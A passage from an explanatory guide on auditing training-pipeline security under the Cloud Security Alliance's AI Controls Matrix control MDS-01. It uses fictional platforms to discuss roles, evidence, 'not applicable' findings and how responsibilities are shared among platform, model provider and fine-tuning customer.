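# Auditing the security of an AI training pipeline run by an orchestrated service provider

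## The control, the parties and the training pipeline

A training pipeline is the set of systems and steps that turn data, code and usually an earlier model into a trained AI model. Someone who can tamper with any of those inputs, or with the systems that process them, can change how the finished model behaves, and its users may not notice for a long time. A company that buys AI services can rarely inspect the pipeline behind them, so it relies on an audit, in which an independent examiner checks the supplier's practices against a published list of requirements, called controls, and reports the gaps.

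The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body best known for its cloud-security standards, publishes one such list, the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). Its control on training pipelines, MDS-01 "Training Pipeline Security", is two sentences long. The first requires an organisation to have, implement and evaluate policies, procedures and "technical measures that ensure the security of the ...". The second requires it to review and update them regularly as threats and good practice change.

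The control's short text does not define the pipeline or set an interval for the reviews, although the matrix's control on audit policies requires a review at least once a year. For detail, an auditor has to turn to the guidelines that the Cloud Security Alliance publishes alongside the controls. These guidelines vary by the type of company being audited. An Orchestrated Service Provider, or platform provider, runs an AI platform between a model's maker and the businesses that adapt the model. The guidelines for auditing one are the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026).

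### How the matrix took shape

*Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) presented the first version of the matrix in July 2025 as an extension of the Cloud Security Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix. That version had 243 controls in 18 domains. The Alliance classified each control by attributes including the party that owns it, the stage of an AI system's life it applies to, and the threats it addresses, such as data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data) and model theft.

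The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) came out a few months later, in October, with guidelines for each role. The implementation guidelines describe how a company should carry out a control, and the auditing guidelines describe what an auditor should check. An interim version, 1.0.3, followed in February 2026 and the current version, 1.1, in June, so an audit report needs to record which version the auditor used.

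Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 controls in the current version, still in 18 domains. The Model Security domain (MDS) has 13 controls and no counterpart in the cloud matrix. Bregkou dates the domain to version 1.0, so an audit against that version should already have covered it, although Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* lists it as new in version 1.1. Several other MDS controls apply to the same systems as MDS-01: MDS-02 covers scanning model files for malicious content, MDS-08 and MDS-09 cover checksums and signatures on models, and MDS-13 covers safe file formats. A single weakness in a pipeline can easily fall under two or three of them.

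The 2025 public-comment draft of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines* described its steps as "not exhaustive or prescriptive", and version 1.1 still tells auditors to use professional judgement. The two-sentence control therefore seems to be the requirement, and the guideline a suggested way of testing it. A finding, meaning a recorded gap between a requirement and the evidence, is easier to defend if the auditor ties it to the control's wording rather than to an example in the guideline.

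### Platform P and the five roles

A fictional company, Platform P, helps distinguish the roles in the matrix. P rents its computers from a large cloud company and hosts two models that other companies made. Model A is open-weight, which means its maker published the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) for anyone to download. P has no contract with that maker. Model B is proprietary, and its maker licenses it to P under contract and delivers the weights to P's storage, where P's customers cannot see them.

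P sells access to both models and, for an extra fee, fine-tuning, which is further training of a supplied model on a customer's own data. During the year under audit, 40 businesses bought fine-tuning, and P ran 1,200 training jobs for them. A training job is one run of the pipeline, with its own data, code, settings, identity and output. P wrote the training code, and customers choose settings from a form but cannot upload their own code. One of the 40 businesses is a software company that sells insurers an assistant for drafting replies to claims.

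The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles, and this small market has all of them:

- The makers of Models A and B are model providers (MP in the matrix). They develop, train and distribute models on which others build.
- P is the platform provider (OSP). It supplies the platform that integrates models and governs their use in businesses.
- The software company is an Application Provider (AP), because it builds a product for end users on top of a model.
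- The insurers are AI Customers (AIC). They consume the finished service and answer for controls inside their own organisations.
- The cloud company is the infrastructure provider, in the matrix a Cloud Service Provider (CSP), and supplies the underlying computers, storage and network.

In the matrix, the software company is an Application Provider that fine-tunes, although P's sales staff would call it a customer and "fine-tuning customer" is a natural name for it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* distinguish three cases and, in the case of fine-tuning, give the Application Provider direct responsibility for that portion of the pipeline. An auditor who used the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) for the software company would be applying the guidelines for the insurers.

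A company's roles depend on what it does, and it can have several. The Alliance's definition of a model provider includes companies that distribute fine-tuned models, so the software company would also become a model provider if it distributed its adapted model to others. P would become one too if it trained its own model.

### One fine-tuning run, from upload to served model

Suppose the software company has 20,000 past claims with approved replies and wants Model A to write the same way. P freezes Model A's weights and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights used together with the frozen ones. The training run has eight steps.

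| Step | Component | What happens | Usual operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload | Upload interface and dataset store | The customer sends its examples and chooses a model and settings | Platform provider, on the infrastructure provider's storage |
| 2. Admission | Control plane, the software that receives and directs requests | The software checks who is asking and creates a training job tied to that customer | Platform provider |
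| 3. Preparation | Preprocessing service | The service converts the examples to the model's format, rejects broken records and sets some aside for testing | Platform provider; some customers do part of this before upload |
| 4. Scheduling | Scheduler | The scheduler queues the job, reserves machines and starts a script | Platform provider, on the infrastructure provider's machines |
| 5. Loading | Model store | The job reads the pre-trained model, the existing model from which training starts | Platform provider, with weights from the model provider |
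| 6. Training | Training code and graphics processors | The code adjusts the adapter and saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals | Platform provider for the code, infrastructure provider for the hardware |
| 7. Evaluation | Test software | The software tries the result on the examples set aside | Platform provider; the customer judges the quality |
| 8. Release | Model registry and programming interface (API) | The registry files the adapter under the customer's name, and the customer's application sends requests to it | Platform provider |

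Published designs for such services are broadly similar, but their differences affect where an auditor has to look. *JoyNexus* (2026) describes a service that trains models for several tenants, meaning customers who share one platform. A central service validates each request and turns it into a job belonging to one tenant. Separate execution services run the jobs on a frozen base model kept in memory for all tenants, and they can group small batches from different tenants. Separation between tenants in this design seems to depend more on software that tracks whose data is whose than on separate machines.

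*Symbiosis* (2025) divides the model similarly. One shared component holds the base model's layers, while each tenant's own process holds that tenant's adapter and certain other layers. The tenant's process sends intermediate results to the shared component and gets results back. Tampering with the shared layers could affect every tenant at once, while tampering with one adapter would harm only one tenant, so P's stored copy of Model A deserves more of an auditor's time than any single finished adapter.

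*Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) presents a design for a fine-tuning service on a supercomputer that divides the work between two management systems. Kubernetes, which runs services across many machines, handles the user-facing tasks of exploring datasets, evaluating results and logging experiments. Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers, runs the training, starting each job from a predefined script. An auditor who inspected only the Kubernetes settings of such a service would miss the system that runs the training.

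The customer sees little of this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a business that fine-tunes a proprietary model by supplying the data and the settings. The business never has access to the weights and has to rely on the provider for both the training and the answers. P's customers are in the same position with Model B. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from the same arrangement, with the provider training on a user's data and hosting the result, and concludes that the provider bears the burden of preventing harmful output. The Alliance, by contrast, holds the fine-tuning customer directly responsible for part of the pipeline's security.

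The pipeline's boundaries are also less settled than the table suggests. The Alliance's text for model providers lists three stages: data preprocessing, model training and integration. *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, includes everything from acquiring data to deploying the model. On the Alliance's list, attaching the finished adapter to P's service is part of the pipeline, but answering the insurers' requests over the following months probably is not.

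### What the auditor of a platform provider checks

The MDS-01 text for platform providers is less than a page long and opens with two reviews. In the policy review, the auditor reads the company's documented procedures for pipeline security and confirms that someone formally approved them. The Alliance names five aspects for these documents to cover: data preprocessing, training orchestration, integration, the use of datasets and pre-trained models, and the security of the codebase. Training orchestration means the software and settings that schedule, start, connect and stop the steps of training. In the table above, it covers steps 2 and 4 and the links between the other steps.

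In the best-practices review, the auditor assesses how far the company follows recognised security practice that applies to a platform provider's role. The only example in the text is the OWASP Top 10, a list of common weaknesses in web applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. That list is relevant to P's upload page and API, but much less so to training. OWASP also has a list for language model applications, which the Alliance mentions under its control on independent assessments but not under MDS-01.

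Four numbered checks come next:

1. Implementation. The auditor establishes whether the company does what its procedures prescribe. The suggested means are reading the configuration of orchestration tools, auditing the security of APIs and interviewing operations staff.
2. Regular review and update. The auditor looks for evidence that the company revisits its security measures and changes them.
3. Coordination. The auditor looks for a clear written division of responsibilities among the platform provider, the model provider and, if it fine-tunes, the Application Provider, and judges how well they communicate.
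4. Data and pre-trained models. The auditor verifies how the platform provider uses and secures both, if its role involves them.

Under a final clause, the auditor records the control as not applicable if the platform provider has no involvement with the training pipeline. However, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) mark MDS-01 "Not Applicable" for the role as a whole. An auditor has to settle this conflict before testing anything.

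In the policy review, four of the five aspects are marked "if applicable", but integration is not. The Alliance gives no reason, and the omission could be a drafting slip, but it makes sense. A platform may leave preprocessing to its customers or run no training code of its own, but one that takes part in the pipeline almost certainly connects a model to its service at some point. At P, integration means filing the finished adapter in the registry, attaching it to the right version of the right model and giving the right tenant access. An auditor who reads the text literally should expect a written integration procedure from every platform provider to which the control applies, and should record a gap if there is none. P also needs procedures for the other four aspects, since it prepares data, schedules jobs, stores both models and wrote the training code.

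The model provider's version, in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), has the same structure but requires much more. The policy review covers the entire training pipeline, with "model training" in place of the platform provider's "training orchestration", and no aspect is marked "if applicable". The implementation check calls for extensive reviews that include "deep code reviews", an examination of how the company handles data, and an assessment of the training infrastructure. This version has no clause for recording the control as not applicable, which is reasonable because a model provider can be expected to have a training pipeline.

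The lighter version fits a platform that only passes jobs along. It fits P less well because P's own engineers wrote the code that trains every adapter, and a flaw there could affect all 40 customers. None of the suggested methods for checking implementation involves reading code, but the Alliance introduces them with "may include", so an auditor can add a code review. In P's case, omitting one would be hard to justify.

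### How an auditor gets evidence

Auditors generally gather evidence in four ways: inquiry (asking people), inspection (examining records and settings), observation (watching work as it happens) and reperformance (repeating a procedure to see whether the result is the same). The Alliance separates inquiry from inspection in some controls, such as LOG-16 on monitoring AI outputs, where the steps have one heading for interviews and another for records and documents. Under MDS-01, it lists interviews and configuration reviews together and lets the auditor decide how to audit an API.

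One of P's safeguards shows how much the four differ in strength. When preprocessing finishes, P's software computes a hash of the prepared dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Before training starts, it computes the hash again and stops the job if the two hashes differ.

The auditor can ask an engineer how this works, but will learn only what the engineer believes happens. Inspecting the configuration and the log entries for a number of past jobs gives better evidence, though it is only as reliable as the log. Watching a job pass through the check shows that the check works on that day, while an auditor is watching. The auditor can also repeat the procedure by taking a stored dataset, computing its hash independently and comparing the result with P's record. This gives the strongest evidence about that dataset, but none about the other 1,199 jobs.

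These methods test whether a control was well designed and whether it operated effectively. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the problem when people follow it as written. It operated effectively if people and systems followed it throughout the audit period. Suppose P's software ran the hash check on every job of the year but kept the recorded hashes in the same folder as the datasets, with the same permissions. The control operated all year but was badly designed, because an intruder who altered a dataset could also replace its hash. If P had instead stored the hashes safely, but an engineer had switched the check off for three weeks in August to clear a backlog, the design would have been sound but the control would not have operated for the whole year.

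Accountants make the same distinction in their reports on service companies. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls at a single date, while a Type II report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. The Alliance gives Type II reports as an example of the outside evidence an auditor might obtain from a model provider, but it sets neither a period nor a sample size for MDS-01 itself.

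It is more specific in its guideline on secure development for model providers, and the method suits P just as well. The auditor first obtains a complete inventory of the models developed or changed during the period, then cross-checks it against the training-job logs and other records before drawing a sample. The cross-check matters because anything missing from the inventory can't be sampled. If P's list has 1,200 jobs and the scheduler's log has 1,260, the missing 60 may be jobs that somebody started outside the normal procedure.

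Even when the list of jobs is complete, a random sample can miss the lapse. If P's jobs were spread evenly over the year, about 69 of the 1,200 ran during the three weeks in August. A random sample of 25 jobs would miss all 69 about 22 percent of the time, and the auditor would conclude that the check had never lapsed. With a sample of 60, the risk falls below 3 percent. It may be less work to ask for the change history of the check's configuration, which should show when the check was switched off and the name of the engineer who did it.

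## Deciding whether the control applies, and recording when it does not

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines, the auditor documents MDS-01 as Not Applicable if a platform provider has "no involvement with the training pipeline". This means that the audited service contains nothing for the control to assess, so the finding is not evidence that anyone trained the platform's models securely.

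Platform P runs training jobs for its customers, so on this rule alone the control would clearly apply. But the implementation guidelines, which the Alliance released on the same day, give a blanket "Not Applicable".

### The conflict inside the matrix

Under MDS-01, the Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidelines for platform providers list only a few shared duties: keep configurations and credentials in a secrets management tool, and log and monitor activity. The Alliance assigns these duties only to model providers and infrastructure providers. P could show the auditor this page and reasonably ask why the audit includes MDS-01.

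Other controls have the same problem. The implementation guidelines give "Not Applicable" for platform providers under six of the 13 Model Security controls (MDS-01, 02, 03, 06, 07 and 10), yet the auditing guidelines contain checks for all six. The auditor may record MDS-01, 02 and 03 as not applicable if the provider has no relevant role, but the Alliance offers no such option for the other three. MDS-04, on documentation requirements, has the opposite mismatch. The platform provider must add deployment details to a model's documentation, but the auditor may still find the control not applicable. It looks as though different people wrote the two sets of guidelines and nobody compared them line by line, but this is a guess.

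The case for treating the label as an exclusion is stronger than it may seem. Its wording is plain, and the Alliance wrote it specifically for this role. Roles in the matrix also follow activities, so one could argue that any company that trains models does so as a model provider, and that a company acting only as a platform provider never has a training pipeline. But this argument would not help P much, because it would move P's training jobs to the model provider's stricter guidelines.

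The case against is stronger, mainly because the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) also have "Not Applicable" under MDS-01. Yet the auditing guidelines make an Application Provider that fine-tunes directly responsible for its part of the pipeline, so the label can't mean that a role never has duties under the control. If it did, neither P nor the software company would be responsible for the fine-tuning run on the 20,000 insurance claims. The maker of Model A has never seen those claims and has no contract with P, and the cloud company only supplies the machines, so nobody would be responsible for P's training code.

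The auditing guidelines for Application Providers also cover businesses that use a model without training it. For them, the Cloud Security Alliance places "responsibility with MP/OSP", meaning the model provider or the platform provider. It also tells the auditor to check that the business examined its suppliers' pipeline security through contracts, certifications and audit reports. Since those suppliers can include platform providers, this suggests that at least some platform providers have pipeline security to examine.

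Two details in the implementation guidelines also support this. Under MDS-07, on hardening models against attack, the Cloud Security Alliance justifies "Not Applicable" on the grounds that the work needs access to the model's files and weights. P has that access to both models, so this reason does not apply to P. The Alliance's advice on managing audits, addressed to platform providers among others, also includes model development processes and the quality of training data in an audit's scope.

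"Not Applicable" in the implementation guidelines most likely means that the Alliance had no advice to offer that role. An auditor can defend the view that MDS-01 applies to a platform provider whenever it takes part in the pipeline, because a blanket exclusion would make the conditional clause in the auditing guidelines redundant. The auditor should still check which party the matrix lists as the control's owner. If the entry omits platform providers, P has a better argument for exclusion, though the conditional clause would still need explaining.

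P can fairly complain that nobody told it how to carry out the control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* list nine measures for MDS-01, including a list of trusted code sources, security reviews of pipeline code, multi-factor authentication for the code repository and separate controls for each stage of the pipeline. An auditor can use them as examples of good measures, but it would be unfair to treat them as requirements for P. The auditor should tell P during planning which reading the audit will follow, and briefly explain the choice in the report.

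### A test for involvement

The Alliance does not define "involvement". The seven questions below, based on the steps of a fine-tuning run, are one way to test for it. The last column lists possible evidence that does not depend only on the company's own statements.

| Question | What counts as a yes | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the provider accept, schedule, start or stop training jobs? | Forwarding a customer's job to another company's training service | API reference, list of job types in the scheduler |
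| 2. Does it store, convert, filter or forward training data? | Holding an uploaded file for ten minutes before sending it on | Storage inventory, upload logs |
| 3. Does it supply the pre-trained model from which a job starts? | Keeping a copy of an open-weight model that training jobs load | Model store's access log |
| 4. Does it supply training code or container images (packaged software environments in which code runs)? | Publishing a ready-made image that customers use for training on their own machines | Code repository, image registry |
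| 5. Does it hold credentials that can read training data, start jobs or change results? | Storing a customer's key to a dataset in the customer's own cloud account | Secrets manager, access settings |
| 6. Does it keep checkpoints or finished adapters, or attach them to its service? | Hosting an adapter that a customer trained elsewhere | Model registry |
| 7. Does it collect prompts, answers or ratings that anyone later uses for training? | Sending conversation logs to a model's maker under a product-improvement clause | Contracts, data exports |

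If the answer to any of the seven questions is yes, the control applies, at least in part. If all seven answers are no and the auditor has checked them, they support a finding of "not applicable".

Question 3 covers only training. A platform that stores a model and runs it to answer requests (inference) is not involved in training just because it holds the weights. It still has duties under other controls, such as checking that nobody has altered the stored model.

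Question 7 is the one an inference-only service is most likely to get wrong. Its staff may believe that the company has nothing to do with training, even though a licence clause lets a model's maker collect customers' conversations and train on them. The platform would then be a source of training data, and anyone who could tamper with its logs could tamper with that data.

Model compression is one borderline case. A platform may make a model cheaper to run by, for example, storing each weight with fewer digits. This changes the weights, and some methods use sample data to choose the new values, but most engineers wouldn't call it training. If the process uses no data and adjusts no weights towards a goal, the control doesn't seem to apply. If it does either, the auditor should probably treat the process as part of the pipeline. In both cases the auditor should record the decision and the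 reason, because another auditor could reasonably decide differently.

The answers have to cover the whole audit period. If a platform sold fine-tuning until March and then withdrew it, the control applied until March, and the jobs from those months need testing. Trial features also count if customers could use them, even if the company never advertised them.

Confirming that a company did no training is harder than confirming that it did, because companies keep no record of things they never did. The auditor has to look where training would have left traces. Platform Q, a second fictional company, hosts Models A and B for inference only. Its cloud bill for the year shows 52,000 hours of graphics-processor time, but its inference service logs account for only 51,620. The other 380 hours went to an engineer's fine-tuning experiment on a separate research cluster.

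If the experimental model never reached a customer, it is outside the audited service, and the auditor can still mark the control as not applicable. But the auditor now knows that Q's staff can train models on Q's infrastructure, and should record that. An interview might not have uncovered the experiment, because the operations manager may not have known about it.

### When only part of the control applies

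The not-applicable clause covers the whole control, while the "if applicable" qualifiers in the policy review allow parts of the control to be skipped. The Cloud Security Alliance also attaches this qualifier to the final check, on datasets and pre-trained models, but not to the check on implementation, the regular review or the coordination with other companies. These three, along with integration, still apply whenever a platform provider is involved.

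The table compares P with two simpler services. The forwarding platform passes its customers' training files to a model maker's own fine-tuning service and later connects them to the fine-tuned model. The adapter host runs no training but lets customers upload adapters they trained elsewhere.

| Part of the control | Platform P | Forwarding platform | Adapter host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preprocessing | Applies | Drops out if the platform forwards files unchanged | Drops out |
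| Training orchestration | Applies | Applies to submitting jobs and tracking their status | Drops out |
| Integration | Applies | Applies to connecting each customer to the right model | Applies to attaching each adapter to the right model and customer |
| Datasets | Applies | Applies while files pass through the platform | Drops out |
| Pre-trained models | Applies | Drops out, because the maker loads its own model | Applies to the stored model that the adapters modify |
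| Security of the codebase | Applies to all training code | Applies to the code that forwards files and jobs | Applies to the code that loads adapters |
| Coordination | Applies | Applies, mainly with the model provider | Applies, mainly with the fine-tuning customer |

The Alliance covers datasets and pre-trained models with a single "if applicable", but a provider may handle only one of them. Of the two, the forwarding platform handles only datasets and the adapter host handles only pre-trained models. An auditor who gave one answer for both would either skip a check that applies or test for something the provider doesn't handle.

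Each part of the control that does not apply needs its own line in the audit record, with a reason. If the report on the forwarding platform left out preprocessing, a customer could not tell whether the platform did none or the auditor had forgotten to check. The line can be short: "Data preprocessing: not applicable. The platform forwards files unchanged; the auditor compared the hashes of 15 files at upload and at dispatch." If the platform later adds a step that removes duplicate records, the next auditor can also see from this line what has changed.

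Partial applicability can let a company make the audit smaller than it should be. P might propose auditing only its inference service and excluding fine-tuning. Companies may choose the scope of a voluntary audit, and the result can be honest if the report's first page names the excluded product. But the 40 businesses that buy fine-tuning would have no audit of the service that handles their data, and "not applicable" beside MDS-01 could easily mislead them. "Outside the scope of this audit" would be more accurate, because P does have a training pipeline.

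### Other conclusions that resemble "not applicable"

Companies and auditors also use "N/A" in at least four situations where the control does apply and the reader of a report would want to act differently.

| Conclusion | Example at Platform P | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not implemented | P has no procedure for reviewing changes to its training code | A finding |
| Not tested | P's licence for Model B bars outsiders from the storage system, so the auditor never saw its settings | The reason, and a statement that the auditor reached no conclusion |
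| Inherited from a supplier | The cloud company guards the buildings that house P's machines | The supplier's name, evidence that it does the work, and P's own check of that evidence |
| The customer's duty | The software company decides which claims to include in its training file | The contract or instructions that tell the customer so |

Inherited duties cause the most confusion because the company does not perform them. *CAIQ v4 Released* (Catteddu, 2021) usefully distinguishes five kinds of control ownership. It explains changes to the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), which cloud companies use to report on their own controls. For each question, a company must choose whether the provider owns the control, the customer owns it, a third party carries it out on the provider's behalf, the provider shares it with the customer, or the provider shares it with a third party.

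When a third party carries out a control, it is fully responsible for the work, but the provider remains fully accountable to its customers. Catteddu's example is a software company that relies on another company's data centre. None of the five kinds of ownership means "not applicable", because somebody owns the control in every case.

Ownership and the yes-or-no answer are therefore separate pieces of information. Google Cloud's *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire Version 4.0.1* (2021) has one column for the answer and another for ownership, followed by columns for the provider's description and the customer's responsibilities. It helps to separate them in an audit record too. Catteddu warned that controls can be left unhandled when provider and customer each assume that the other is in charge. A careless "N/A" makes this more likely. P's contracts need to specify which duties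 belong to whom.

Auditors can also easily misrecord a control that applies but was not triggered during the year. For example, P may have a well-designed procedure for deleting a customer's checkpoints when a contract ends, but if no contract ended that year, the auditor can't see the procedure work. The record should state that no contract ended, because "not applicable" would suggest that P doesn't need the procedure.

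### How other schemes record exclusions

Copying an exclusion from one audit or certificate to another is unsafe because the schemes differ too much. P may already have other audits and certificates, and its staff will be tempted to reuse exclusions between them.

| Scheme | Where the exclusion appears | What has to accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, on information security management | Statement of Applicability, the company's list of the controls it needs | A justification for each excluded control from the standard's reference list |
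| ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management | Statement of Applicability | A justification, which may rest on the company's risk assessment |
| PCI DSS, on payment-card data | The assessor's finding for each requirement | An account of how the assessor confirmed that the requirement does not apply |
| SOC 2 | The company's description of its system | The reason why a criterion is not relevant |
| CAIQ | The answer "NA" | Space for a justification, and a separate choice of ownership |

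The two ISO standards allow a company to leave out a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, but MDS-01 has no such exception. If P decided that tampering with training data was unlikely and omitted a related control from its ISO/IEC 42001 statement, the omission might be acceptable under that standard, but MDS-01 would still apply because P runs a pipeline. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) describes a designation that requires both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a completed questionnaire on the AI Controls Matrix. A company seeking that designation may be tempted to copy omissions from its ISO/IEC 42001 statement into the questionnaire.

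PCI DSS has the most useful model for an auditor. Its report template has separate findings for requirements that are in place, not in place, not applicable and not tested. An assessor who chooses "not applicable" has to describe the testing that confirmed it. A single "not tested" finding means the assessor has to label the whole assessment as partial, which stops a company from quietly skipping a requirement it would fail. The Alliance sets no such rules for MDS-01, but an auditor can follow the same practice.

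SOC 2 handles suppliers better. A company can leave a supplier's controls out of its report, which accountants call the carve-out method, but it must then describe the supplier's service and the kinds of controls it expects the supplier to operate. Or it can include the supplier's controls in the examination. Either way, the supplier's work remains visible in the report. This approach would also suit the cloud company that supplies P's machines.

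The Alliance's own questionnaire for AI, the AI-CAIQ, may not accept "NA" as an answer. Companies publish completed questionnaires in the STAR registry, the Alliance's public list of assessed services. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for NSDA AI* (2026) describes the CAIQ as a set of "Yes/No/NA questions" but the AI-CAIQ as a set of "Yes/No questions". The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Critical AI SaaS on Google Cloud* (2026) has the same wording for the AI-CAIQ.

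The contrast suggests that the Alliance left out "NA" deliberately, but it is a weak basis for a rule about permitted answers, because the wording is standard text that the Alliance repeats across listings. The form itself determines which answers are permitted, so a company should check the version it intends to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025) explains the columns of version 1.0.2, and a newer form has since appeared.

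If the form offers only "Yes" and "No", an inference-only service such as Q is better off answering "No" with a written explanation. Answering "Yes" would mean claiming security measures for a pipeline that does not exist. "No" is true, although it looks like a failure to anyone who reads only the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) has a section for justifying answers and supplying evidence.

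The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies answer "Yes" when a control has minor gaps, if they document the gaps with a plan and a target date for closing them. This doesn't help Q, which has no gap to close. The auditor can still write "not applicable" in their own record, whatever answers the form permits.

### A sound record and a defective one

The Alliance prescribes no format for recording that MDS-01 does not apply. The following record for Platform Q contains enough information for another auditor to check the conclusion without repeating the work.

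| Entry | Record for Platform Q |
|---|---|
| Control | MDS-01, AI Controls Matrix version 1.1, auditing guidelines for platform providers |
| Scope | Q's hosted inference service in all regions, 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. An internal research cluster is outside the scope. |
| Conclusion | Not applicable, whole control |
| Reason | Q runs Models A and B only to answer requests. It sells no fine-tuning and accepts no adapters. It does not train on customers' prompts or answers, or pass them to anyone who does. The answer to all seven involvement questions is no. |
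| Evidence | API reference and its change history, with no training function at any time in the period. Scheduler's list of job types. Cloud bill matched to inference logs, with the remaining 380 hours traced to the research cluster. Model registry, showing that no model from the cluster entered the service. Licence for Model B, which forbids its maker to train on Q's logs. List of data exports. Interview with the head of operations. |
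| Who holds the duty | The makers of Models A and B, for the pipelines that produced those models. Q has no audit report from the maker of Model A. |
| Controls that still apply | Among others, MDS-08 (integrity checks), MDS-09 (signatures) and MDS-13 (safe file formats), each with its own test |
| Approval | Q's head of security proposed the conclusion. The lead auditor approved it. Both sign by name. |
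| Date | 20 October 2026 |
| Events that reopen the decision | Any fine-tuning product, including a trial. Acceptance of customers' adapters. Use of customer data for training by anyone. Release of a model from the research cluster. A new version of the matrix. Otherwise, the next annual audit. |

The entry on who holds the duty includes the fact that Q cannot show how the maker of Model A secured its training, because a reader could otherwise assume that somebody had checked. The record also lists the events that reopen the decision, because Q could launch a fine-tuning product the week after the audit and leave its customers relying on an outdated conclusion.

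Now suppose that P's compliance manager, hoping to save time, hands the auditor a record for P's own service.

| What P's manager wrote | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "MDS-01: N/A." | It has no version, period or scope, so a reader can't tell whether it covers the fine-tuning product. |
| "We don't train models. Our customers do." | P schedules the jobs, wrote the training code and stores both models. The customers also have duties, but this doesn't remove P's. |
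| "The CSA guideline says Not Applicable." | The manager cites the implementation guidelines and ignores the auditing guidelines. A label for a role is no substitute for facts about the service. |
| "Our cloud provider handles security." | If a supplier performs part of the control, the control applies, and P needs evidence of the supplier's work. |
| "Low risk. No incidents this year." | Low risk is no ground for exclusion under MDS-01, and P might not have noticed an incident. |
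| "Evidence: confirmed with product team." | The only evidence is a conversation, and nobody compared it with the job log. |
| "Approved by: Platform Engineering." | No named person takes responsibility, and this team runs the pipeline that the audit would examine. |
| "Date: carried over from last year." | Nobody looked at the service again, and the record names no event that would reopen the decision. |

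The manager could quickly correct the record's format, but its conclusion would still be wrong. P's scheduler log is enough to answer yes to the first involvement question, so the auditor should reject the record and plan tests for every part of the control.

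## Dividing responsibilities between platform, model provider and fine-tuning customer

Before testing P's pipeline, the auditor needs to know which parts of the work P is responsible for. The coordination check in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for platform providers addresses this.

An auditor can read contracts to learn who is supposed to do what, but needs records of past events, or a rehearsal, to learn whether a warning reaches the right people. P could promise to notify its customers within 72 hours and still fail to do so because nobody keeps the contact list up to date.

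The check omits the infrastructure provider, although P's cloud company supplies the machines for every training job. The MDS-01 checks in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) cover storage, networks, physical security, access and incident response, but not coordination with the platform. An auditor who followed only MDS-01 might never ask whether P or the cloud company separates one customer's training job from another's.

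Another control, STA-03, does include the cloud company. It concerns shared responsibility across the supply chain, and the Cloud Security Alliance tells the auditor to review a responsibility matrix that includes infrastructure providers and to look for "unowned responsibilities". If P and its cloud company have never divided their duties, the auditor can therefore record this as a finding under STA-03.

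P has no contract with the maker of Model A, and open-weight licences usually disclaim any warranty. It would be unfair to fault P for lacking an agreement that the maker doesn't offer. But P chose to sell the model, so it should state in its own documents that it is responsible for the checks nobody else has promised to make.

### How the division changes when a customer trains

The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes three cases for Application Providers, and each leaves P with different work.

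| What the customer does | What the customer's auditor checks | What remains with P |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a model without training it | Safe use of the model, and the customer's research into its suppliers' pipeline security | Evidence about every part of the pipeline that P operates |
| Fine-tunes a supplied model | The customer's fine-tuning procedures, code, data and infrastructure, and its research into the base model's provider | The parts of fine-tuning that the customer cannot see or control |
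| Trains a whole model, which the Alliance calls rare | Everything in the model provider's guidelines | Any scheduling, storage or isolation that P still supplies |

One customer can fall under two cases at once. The software company might use Model B unmodified to summarise letters while fine-tuning Model A to draft replies. P therefore needs to explain the customer's duties for each product.

For customers that only use a model, the Alliance does not divide responsibility between the model provider and the platform. At P, the sensible division makes the maker of Model B responsible for how it trained the weights, and P responsible for storing and serving the files it received.

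Responsibility for fine-tuning is harder to divide. The Cloud Security Alliance tells the customer's auditor to review the fine-tuning code and configuration, the source and storage of the data, and the security of the infrastructure. The software company can't supply most of this material, so its auditor would have to rely on P's audit. If P's auditor left out the training code because the customer has "direct responsibility" for fine-tuning, nobody would examine it.

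It makes more sense to hold each company responsible for what it controls. The software company chooses the examples and settings, decides which employees may submit jobs, and judges whether the result is good enough to use. P is responsible for the rest of the training service, including the code.

The Alliance's text also oddly leaves the platform out of what fine-tuning customers have to examine. They have to examine only the provider of the base model, whereas customers that only use a model have to examine the model provider, the platform or both. Yet fine-tuning customers depend more on the platform, because they give it their data. Careful customers will ask P for evidence anyway.

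The full-training case would move responsibility for the training code to the customer, who would bring its own. P doesn't sell this service.

### Performing a duty and answering for it

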